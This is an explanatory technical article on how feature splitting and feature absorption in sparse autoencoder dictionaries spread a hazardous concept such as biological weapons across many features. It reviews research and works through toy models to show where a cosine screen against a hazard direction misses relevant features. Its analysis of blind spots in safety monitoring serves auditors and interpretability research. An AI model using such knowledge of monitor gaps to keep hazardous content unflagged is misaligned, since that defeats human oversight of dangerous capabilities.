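# How feature splitting and absorption spread a hazardous concept across many dictionary features

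## Dictionary features and the test against a hazard direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's internal activity from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as a city or a type of programming error, so SAEs have become a common tool in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

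Safety auditors use the same dictionaries more narrowly, to find the features that represent a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, and then monitor or suppress them. One method that takes little compute is to find a direction that represents the subject and flag every feature that points roughly the same way.

A large dictionary may have no single feature for the hazardous subject. The subject can split into several narrower features (feature splitting), or a narrower feature can represent the general subject as well, so the general feature does not activate (feature absorption). Each of these features may align only weakly with the hazard direction, in which case the auditor's test does not flag it.

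### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the activation, a vector x with n entries, where n usually runs to a few thousand. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation is a weighted sum:

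x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aⱼ is the direction for concept j, and zⱼ measures how strongly the text expresses that concept. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. An auditor needs only the concept in question to be a direction. But the survey also notes that evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models, so the auditor has to check each case.

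A model has to handle far more concepts than it has dimensions. It can because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions overlap slightly and the model tolerates some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if a text expresses at most k of m concepts, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover each concept to within a fixed error. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few concepts occur together.

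### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and the weights from activations alone, with no labels. It does this in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (first line) turns the activation x into a list f of M feature activations, where M is much larger than n. The function σ sets most of them to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is a ReLU, which zeroes negative values. JumpReLU SAEs zero everything below a learned threshold, and TopK SAEs keep only the K largest entries. The decoder (second line) approximates x with x̂, a sum of the columns of W_dec weighted by the entries of f. Column i is the decoder direction dᵢ of feature i, and the columns together form the dictionary.

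Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the problem has no useful answer, because a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can rebuild x exactly in infinitely many ways. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, and another fix is to hold every column at length 1. Many newer SAEs instead penalise the number of non-zero activations. With either penalty, training favours the sparser of two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well, whether or not its features match concepts that a person would name.

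An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is written M. Its sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, each with an L0 below 300. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) covers three small Qwen3 models. An auditor of an open model can often download a dictionary instead of training one.

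Each feature has two directions. The encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. In Gemma Scope 2, the two start out identical but can diverge during training.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction along which the model represents it. Garg and colleagues use the example of two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.6. A vector that detects "cat" without responding to "happy" must be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so its cosine with the "cat" direction can be at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

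### Where a hazard direction comes from

To find a hazard direction, an auditor runs two sets of texts through the model, one about the hazardous subject and one about other things, and records the activations at some layer. There are two common ways to turn these activations into a vector.

The first way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that tells the two sets apart. With logistic regression, training finds a weight vector w and an offset b that bring the logistic function of w·x + b as close as possible to the labels. The hazard direction h is w scaled to length 1. The second way needs no training. It takes the average activation of each set, μ⁺ and μ⁻, and scales the difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ to length 1.

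Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case where the texts also vary in a second concept whose direction overlaps with the one of interest. Logistic regression then tilts the probe away from the second concept to reduce interference, as the "cat" detector tilts away from "happy", while the difference of means recovers the intended direction. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as the others, and interventions along their directions had more effect on the model's output. An auditor who will compare h with decoder directions therefore has reason to prefer the difference of means, since both are then meant to show how the model represents the concept rather than how best to detect it. However, the difference of means picks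 up anything that differs on average between the two sets, so if all the hazardous texts are technical and the others are casual chat, part of h will represent technical writing.

The choice of labels matters as much as the formula. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) uses a difference of means to get a direction for harmful instructions and shows that it is distinct from the direction for the model's refusal to answer. In one prompting task, pushing activations along the two directions had opposite effects. An auditor who labelled texts by whether the model refused them would therefore get a different h from one who labelled them by subject. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing the cosines between directions from several probe types as a check. Values well below 1 mean that the methods have found different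 directions.

Probes for hazardous subjects are already practical tools. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests linear probes that detect harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and finds them about as robust to a fixed set of attacks as fine-tuned classifier models. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible. However, even a probe that separates the two sets of texts very well can have a direction that differs somewhat from the one along which the model represents the subject.

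### The single-feature screen

With a hazard direction in hand, the simplest screen is one line. Flag feature i if

cos(dᵢ, h) = dᵢ·h / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖h‖) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the auditor picks. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. This number is the feature's alignment. When the decoder columns have length 1, a single matrix product, W_decᵀh, gives the alignment of every feature in the dictionary, and the auditor does not have to run the model on any further text.

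There is no standard value for τ. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, or 0.016 when n is 4,096, so even an alignment of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance for any one feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts features in two dictionaries as the same only if their cosine is at least 0.7. A feature whose alignment falls between 0.1 and 0.7 is related to the hazard but is plainly not "the" hazard feature. The auditor has many of these features to read if τ is low, while a high τ excludes them all.

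The argument for using the decoder rather than the encoder is that the decoder direction dᵢ shows what a feature contributes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder directions mostly reflect the pressure towards sparsity, so features with similar encoders need not have similar content. But a screen that uses only the decoder cannot detect whether a feature ever fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching encoder entry is almost never selected to be active. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, 65% of the features did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens, but the screen would still score them. Cosine similarity also misses what features do in combination. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which is about how features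 in one layer feed those in later layers, notes that two features with low cosine similarity to a target can still produce it together.

The cosine screen is a blunt test, but it is useful because it does not rely on feature descriptions. Nobody can read through descriptions of a million features, and the descriptions are not very reliable. A language model usually writes them from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested such labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. Karne picked features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, then checked whether they also fired on the same sentence in Serbian. The features failed to fire on the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as on an English rewording,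 and nothing in the labels indicated this. Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound, because the features were selected using English and Russian sentences. The study did not look at hazards, but the same concern applies to them. When a feature fires rarely, the labelling model has few examples to work from, and a label for a very narrow feature may name the narrow thing without mentioning the hazard it belongs to.

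### Parent and child concepts

Hazardous subjects, like most subjects, include broader and narrower concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one concept as the parent of another if it is present every time the other, the child, is present. Mathematics is the parent of algebra, for example, because any text about algebra is also about mathematics, though many texts about mathematics contain no algebra. The parent is therefore at least as common as each child, and usually much more common.

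Such chains can run to several levels. In an SAE with 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs from which features fire together, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. For hazards, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) treats CBRN weapons as one risk area, with the four kinds of weapon beneath it. Biological weapons are a child of that area and have children of their own. One is the treaty banning them, which shows that a child of a hazardous topic need not be hazardous. An auditor would normally compute h from texts on the parent to catch the whole subject.

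The screen assumes that if the model represents the hazardous concept, a single dictionary feature is well aligned with it. Chanin and colleagues found evidence for this assumption when they trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect words that begin with it. For every letter, they found one feature, or at most a couple, whose encoder direction stood out from the rest in its cosine with the probe.

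Peng and colleagues formalize the assumption by counting a concept as recovered if at least one dictionary direction has an inner product above some value η with the concept's own direction. They prove that a dictionary recovers a concept, given a suitable level of sparsity, under two main conditions. First, the concept's frequency must be at least some constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the concepts too rare to be included in a dictionary of that size. Second, for any two concepts, each must sometimes occur without the other. Their simulations recover many more concepts than the proof guarantees, so the first condition is probably stricter than necessary. Even so, a hazardous concept fits neither condition well, because it is likely to be rare in ordinary training text and it belongs to a hierarchy, where a child never occurs without its parent. Their separate theorem for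 hierarchies guarantees only that some features will fire when the parent or the child is present. It does not determine the directions of those features, which are all that the screen measures.

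## How one concept becomes several features as the dictionary grows

The screen needs one feature that stands for the whole hazardous subject, and a larger dictionary may no longer have one. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first described how this happens. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model and compared their features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers named this feature splitting.

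One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. Together the three covered what the single feature had covered. Few people listing the kinds of base64 in advance would have included encoded text, so an auditor cannot assume that a hazardous subject will split into the categories an expert would choose.

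Bricken and colleagues also found that features at one dictionary size can both split and merge to form the features at the next, so splitting does not follow a simple tree. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal list of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary represents the same content less specifically. If that is right, a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one and splitting does little harm.

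### Why narrower features lower the loss

Peng and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the concept pet and its subconcepts dog and cat. Suppose that the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Half the texts are about dogs, with activation pet + dog, and half are about cats, with activation pet + cat.

If the SAE has one feature for this family, the best decoder direction points mostly along the pet direction, with smaller, equal components along dog and cat. The feature fires on every text in the family, so it looks like a pet feature. But it adds the same vector for dogs as for cats, and it leaves a quarter of each activation's squared length unexplained.

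With two features, the training loss is lower if one represents pet + dog and the other pet + cat. Using one for pet and the other for dog alone would leave out half of every cat activation. The pet + dog and pet + cat features reconstruct every activation exactly, with one feature active at a time, but neither fires on both dogs and cats.

With three features, the SAE could represent pet, dog and cat separately. The reconstruction would also be exact, but every text would need two active features rather than one. A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours the combined features. So does an L1 penalty, because the activations sum to 1.41 with combined features and 2 with separate ones. The SAE can then use the third feature for another subject.

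| Decoder directions used | Features needed | Active per text | Squared error (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pet, some dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| pet + dog, pet + cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| pet, dog, cat | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Splitting appears as the dictionary grows because it requires extra features. It can happen even when the concepts don't form a hierarchy. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three shapes that each come in three colours. A dictionary can describe all nine combinations with six features, two active at a time, or with nine features, one active at a time. With nine, "blue" exists only as blue square, blue circle and blue triangle.

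### Detecting a split with a k-sparse probe

When a feature misses many cases of a concept, the concept may have split, or the dictionary may just represent it badly. Chanin and colleagues distinguish the two with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe limited to k features. To choose the features, they train a logistic regression on all the feature activations, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and keep the k features with the largest weights. For each k from 1 to 15, they then train an ordinary probe on those k features and compute its F1 score, which is high only if the probe catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. If adding one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that feature as another piece of the concept. They picked this threshold by inspection, having seen rises of 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases.

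Their clearest example is the letter L. It comes from a dictionary in Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. The dictionary has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, and was trained on the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two of its features align with the probe for words that begin with L. One fires on lower-case l and the other on upper-case L, so a probe that uses only one of them misses many words, and F1 rises sharply when the probe uses two features (k = 2) instead of one. For the letter N, F1 hardly changes as k grows, so a single feature is enough.

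Chanin and colleagues do not consider such a split necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to find. The same is true for the hazard screen, provided the auditor keeps looking after the first match. They also measured splitting in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and found more splits per letter at lower L0. We would expect this from the pet example, since combined features are worthwhile only if active features are penalized.

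The test is less reliable when the pieces are small. Suppose a concept has split into 100 features, each firing on a different hundredth of the relevant texts and nowhere else. A probe that uses one of them has an F1 of about 0.02, and a probe that uses two has about 0.04. The rise is below the 0.03 threshold, so the test misses the split. With 50 equal pieces, the test would count only eight. An auditor checking for a hazardous subject should therefore look at F1 at k = 1 and its total rise over the whole range of k, as well as the individual steps.

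### How much of a larger dictionary is new

Larger dictionaries also contain features for concepts that smaller ones left out. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) distinguishes these from features produced by splitting by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE represents it twice.

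Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they use a shortcut to classify each feature in the larger SAE. They compare its decoder direction with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and treat the feature as novel if the highest cosine similarity is 0.7 or less. For example, a feature for the word "with" had a counterpart at 0.99, while the closest matches for a feature that fires on "make sure" were at about 0.3.

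By this measure, about 35% of the features in a larger dictionary are novel. The other 65% either repeat features of the smaller dictionary or are split versions of them. The share varies with dictionary size. Doubling a dictionary for the small model GPT-2 from 768 to 1,536 features produced 657 novel features, or 43% of the larger dictionary. The shortcut worked well for these, since 628 of them lowered the error when added. It worked less well for the remaining 879, of which 281 also lowered the error, so some features that resemble old ones still add information. The threshold matters too, and in the later paper Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope dictionaries.

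For the features that are not novel, every pair whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold is linked, and each linked group in the smaller SAE is then replaced with its counterparts from the larger one. These swaps almost always lowered L0, but most did not improve the reconstruction. So this part of the larger dictionary mainly makes the code sparser, as in the pet example.

Some features in the larger SAE were close to several features in the smaller one at once, which suggests that they are combinations. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They used a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 features, about four of which are active for each direction. The meta-SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, space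 and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

A language model could often identify a feature from descriptions of its parts, choosing correctly among five features 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest equivalents from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a sum of these broader parts leaves out much of what distinguishes a narrow feature. If a feature for a narrow hazardous subject breaks down like the Einstein feature, the general hazard will be one of several parts.

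Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. On eight datasets, they tested how accurately the best single feature detects a labelled concept and found no consistent trend with dictionary size. They studied only two small models and no very large dictionaries, so general features could reappear in larger ones.

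### Whether general features return

Peng and colleagues prove that if the linear representation hypothesis holds and concepts occur in every combination, the most economical dictionary consists of the concepts' own directions. Any smaller dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features at once for some texts. The theorem does not cover the pet family, because dog never occurs without pet.

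Real dictionaries are too small to hold every concept, and they rebuild activations only approximately. With suitable sparsity, such a dictionary still recovers a concept that is common enough relative to all those left out. A larger dictionary leaves fewer concepts out, so a concept that qualifies at one size qualifies at every larger size. Dictionaries of increasing size therefore recover a growing list of the most common concepts, a result called the recovery principle. But the guaranteed list is short. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the length of the list grows only with the square root of the dictionary size.

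Their theorem for hierarchies guarantees that a large enough dictionary has a feature for the parent and one for each child. In the table above, the combined features win even when there is room for three, because the table fixes the strengths of the concepts, whereas the theorem requires them to vary. Suppose that a text expresses pet at strength 1 and dog at 0.2. A feature for pet + dog adds the two in equal parts, so its best fit leaves a squared error of 0.32. Separate features for pet and dog leave no error, as long as the sparsity setting allows both to be active.

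The theory therefore predicts that a small dictionary has one feature for the family, a medium one has a combined feature for each child, and a large one has separate features for the parent and the children. Peng and colleagues call the loss of the parent at the medium size mesoscale feature splitting.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on the embeddings of about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 features. They raised K, the number of features active for each text, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

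In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary, at a cosine of at least 0.7. These were mostly the common features. For comparison, retraining the Gemini dictionary from a different random start reproduced 87.0% of its features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

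A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for counting a feature as persistent. In the pet example, the one-feature direction has a cosine of 0.87 with pet + dog, so it would count as persistent even though it had split. Peng and colleagues also matched features by whether their activations rise and fall together across texts, which is less likely to make this mistake when a concept has split into many pieces. By that measure, the persistent shares were 59.7% and 66.4%, so most features in these dictionaries persist by either measure.

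For parents and children, they used three sets of labelled concepts:

- the first letters and first two letters of 200,000 English words
- the continents and countries of about 69,000 cities
- the biological classification of about 123,000 species, from kingdom down to genus

For each label, they used half of the data to find the single feature that detected it best, then measured that feature's F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of all three hierarchies, including the most general.

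Some letters showed the predicted dip and recovery. The table below gives the fraction of words with a given beginning on which the best feature for "starts with a" fired in each listed Gemini dictionary from Peng and colleagues.

| Dictionary size | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

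In the middle dictionary, narrower features had taken over most words beginning with ab, ap and as, which is close to the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe. Peng and colleagues wrote the direction of that dictionary's ab- feature as a weighted sum of directions from the largest dictionary, with weights of 0.85 on "ab" and 0.36 on "a". The feature fired only on ab- words, but its direction still had a smaller component along the general "a" direction.

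However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same K as the largest, 128. In the original series, K increased with dictionary size, so the parent feature may have returned at large sizes as much because of the looser sparsity as because of the extra features. They suggest that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. The experiment is stronger evidence that the wrong sparsity splits features than that a larger dictionary alone restores the parent feature.

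### Weighing the evidence for a chat model

The two groups' headline figures are compatible because Bussmann and Leask measure the share of the larger dictionary that is new, while Peng and colleagues measure the share of the smaller dictionary that survives. A dictionary can double in size and keep 70% of its old features, and a third of the features in the larger dictionary can still represent new concepts.

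Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a lasting property of large dictionaries or a sign of poor settings. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues cannot settle this, because they grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 features, while L0 (the average number of features active per token) stayed between about 35 and 44. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, dictionaries that grow this much without using more features per token may well be too sparse, and their features should split. Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of Anthropic's large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has close neighbours for other places in San Francisco. They predict that a less sparse dictionary would have a separate feature for the region and much less similar directions for the places, but they have not tested this on Claude.

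They also haven't tested it on the internal activations of any chat model, which they name as a natural next step. An embedding summarises a whole text and mainly has to convey the text's subject. In a chat model, the activation for a single token also carries grammar, position and whatever helps to predict the next word. The number of concepts active at once may be quite different, so a good K for embeddings is weak evidence for a good L0 in a chat model.

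Even with embeddings, the continent experiment worked only because each input was a question about the city's continent. When the input was just the city's name, no dictionary of any size detected the continent reliably. Similarly, a chat model's activations on a narrow text may lack a general concept unless the context makes it relevant.

An auditor could respond by choosing a dictionary with a higher L0. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features at high L0 fire on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones. Scores were best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also varied by letter, so there may be no single L0 that suits every concept.

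Enlarging the dictionary cannot always make a group of features match a concept exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study when features in SAEs with ReLU encoders can do this by all firing together on the concept's texts and on no others. They prove that no number of features is enough if some weighted average of the concept's own activations equals the activation of another text. They warn that this is a particular difficulty for hierarchies, where the features must separate a child concept from the rest of its parent.

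But if Peng and colleagues are right about chat models too, a sufficiently large dictionary with suitable sparsity would have a general feature for biological weapons that fires whenever a narrower one does. The auditor could then monitor the subject with that feature alone. The narrower features might hardly align with the hazard direction. Among the features for two-letter beginnings and the letter a, the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest, as those features lost their shared direction.

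But how large is "sufficiently large" depends on the subject, because under the recovery principle a growing dictionary recovers the most frequent concepts first. The same dictionary could have clean general features for music and food while a rare subject is still in the middle stage, with its general direction spread over narrow features. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from good results on common concepts that a dictionary is large enough for a subject as rare as biological weapons.

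## How a specific feature takes over a general one

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting. When a concept splits, the general feature disappears, and an auditor who searches for it can see that it is missing. In absorption, the general feature remains and fires on most of the right texts, failing only where a narrower feature has taken over. An auditor who monitored such a feature for biological weapons would have little warning of these failures, since the texts on which it fires most strongly would all be about biological weapons.

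Chanin and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They first demonstrated it in a toy model, where they chose the concepts themselves and so knew what a correct dictionary would contain.

### A toy model with four concepts

The four concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space of 50 dimensions. Whenever a concept is present, it adds exactly its own direction to the activation. Concept 0 is present in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. The SAE had four features, enough to have one for each concept.

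When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each, with the encoder and decoder both pointing along the concept's direction. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Concept 1 still occurred in 5% of activations, but only when concept 0 did too. This made concept 0 the parent and concept 1 its child, present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The SAE now learned a different pair of features for them:

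| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Fires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent feature | parent − child | parent | the parent is present without the child |
| Child feature | child | parent + child | the child is present |
| Other two features | own concept | own concept | their own concept is present |

The minus sign in the first row creates the gap. When both concepts are present, the activation is parent + child, and its inner product with parent − child is 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent feature does not fire. The reconstruction is still exact because the child feature's decoder includes both directions.

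The parent feature does not activate on a fifth of the parent's occurrences, even though its decoder matches the parent direction exactly. A screen that compared the two directions would give a cosine of 1 despite these misses.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

As with the combined features in the pet example, a text that contains the child needs one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues turn this into a proof by defining a number δ, between 0 and 1, for how much of the parent direction has moved into the child feature. If p is the parent direction and c the child direction, the two features are:

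parent feature: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child feature: encoder c, decoder c + δp

At δ = 0 the features are separate, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. If only the parent is present, the parent feature fires at strength 1 and rebuilds p. If both are present, the parent feature fires at 1 − δ and the child feature at 1, which gives (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ, and only the sparsity penalty can distinguish between them. Let P₁₁ be the probability that both concepts are present and P₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. The expected L1 penalty is then

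P₁₁(2 − δ) + P₁₀

which falls steadily as δ grows, provided the child ever occurs. In the toy model it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof does not limit the length of the decoder columns, and the child feature's column grows from 1 to 1.41 as δ rises. SAEs normally include some correction for column length, so they get only part of this reduction in the penalty. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column, the total for a text with both concepts is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This total still keeps falling as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds, but the expected penalty in the toy model only drops to 0.27.

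A penalty on the number of active features also leads to absorption, but by a different path. Both features fire at any δ below 1, so moving some of the parent direction into the child feature does not reduce the penalty until the parent feature switches off. In a JumpReLU SAE, the parent feature switches off slightly before δ reaches 1, when its activation drops below its threshold.

The proof compares only the solutions that δ describes, and some other solution might be better than all of them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy under an L1 penalty, for any data and an ideal encoder. These conditions imply that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only while another one is firing. If a "labrador" feature fires only when a "dog" feature does, some small change to the pair lowers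 the loss, whatever the angle between their directions. Splitting removes this nesting by giving each breed its own feature. Absorption also removes it, but the "dog" feature remains and comes to mean "a dog of some breed that has no feature of its own".

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 features active enough to test, no pair violated it. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on text unlike its training data, such as computer code or French Wikipedia, and they were mostly nested pairs. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical feature did. If a dictionary has no nested features, that is weak evidence that the model's own concepts aren't nested, because training removes nested features even when the concepts are nested. Peng and colleagues found many parent-child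 pairs in their embedding dictionaries, but Dorrell's condition does not apply to those dictionaries because they were TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

So far each text has contained one child at most. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider texts that contain k children of the same parent, where each child adds the parent direction plus a specific part of length α. Suppose every active feature costs λ. Using k child features costs kλ and leaves no error, while using the parent feature alone costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The parent feature is cheaper when

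λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the penalty must exceed 2 to favour the general feature in texts with two children, and 1.33 in texts with four. With a single child, no penalty is high enough. A text about one narrow subject therefore favours the narrow feature, while a broad survey can favour the general one. Confusingly, *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the second outcome, in which the children disappear into the parent. The evidence from a real model is less direct. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the relation between parent and child decoder directions varied across families of words in the order the formula predicts. But pushing activations along the parent direction had about the same effect on the model's output as pushing them along the child directions, so the experiment does not isolate a distinct parent feature.

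### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by using the task of naming a word's first letter. "Starts with S" is a parent of every word that begins with S, and the correct labels are known. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although a linear probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

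Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and those examples don't suggest that it has anything to do with spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of that of the main feature, 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature fires on its own words. A feature's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times its decoder's component in that direction, so the stronger activation roughly offsets the weaker alignment. Feature 1085 therefore adds about as much "starts with S" to the activation as feature 6510 would have.

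This shows that the information is in the activation, but the model might not use it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does with an ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and observing what changes. The prompt listed several words with their first letters, then a word whose first letter the model had to supply. The score was the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for that token) minus the average logit of the 25 wrong letters. They zeroed one feature at a time at the position of the word, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in so the rest of the activation stayed the same. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by well under 0.5.

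The drop could still have come from some other content of feature 1085, such as the meaning of "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction h from the feature's decoder direction d:

d′ = d − (d·h)h

Zeroing what was left had no significant effect, so nearly all of the feature's direction is irrelevant to this task. The model depends on the part they had removed to name the letter, and that part accounts for only 1.4% of the squared length of d (a cosine of 0.12).

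If "starts with S" were a hazard, a screen with a threshold of 0.2 would flag feature 6510 but miss feature 1085. The auditor would have a plausible hazard feature that never fires on one of the hazard's special cases. A threshold of 0.1 would catch both features.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases across all 26 letters. For each letter, the procedure is as follows:

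1. Use a k-sparse probe to find the main features for the letter. There may be more than one, as with the upper-case and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each active feature on those words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to zeroing the features one by one.
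4. Count a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next feature by at least 1.0.

The result is a simple fraction:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

The cosine threshold is so low that an unrelated feature could easily pass. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold only to skip obviously unrelated features before the more compute-heavy ablation step. Most of the absorbing features they found had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. The margin of 1.0 does more to determine which features count as absorbing, and they report that any margin from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well.

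The rate is probably an underestimate, as they acknowledge. It counts a word only if the main features do not fire at all, so a general feature that fires at a tenth of its normal strength does not count as absorbed. It also requires a single dominant feature. If two narrow features each carried half of the "starts with S" direction, their ablation effects would be about equal and neither would have the required margin over the other. This second restriction could matter a good deal for a hazardous subject, whose content could easily be spread over several active features.

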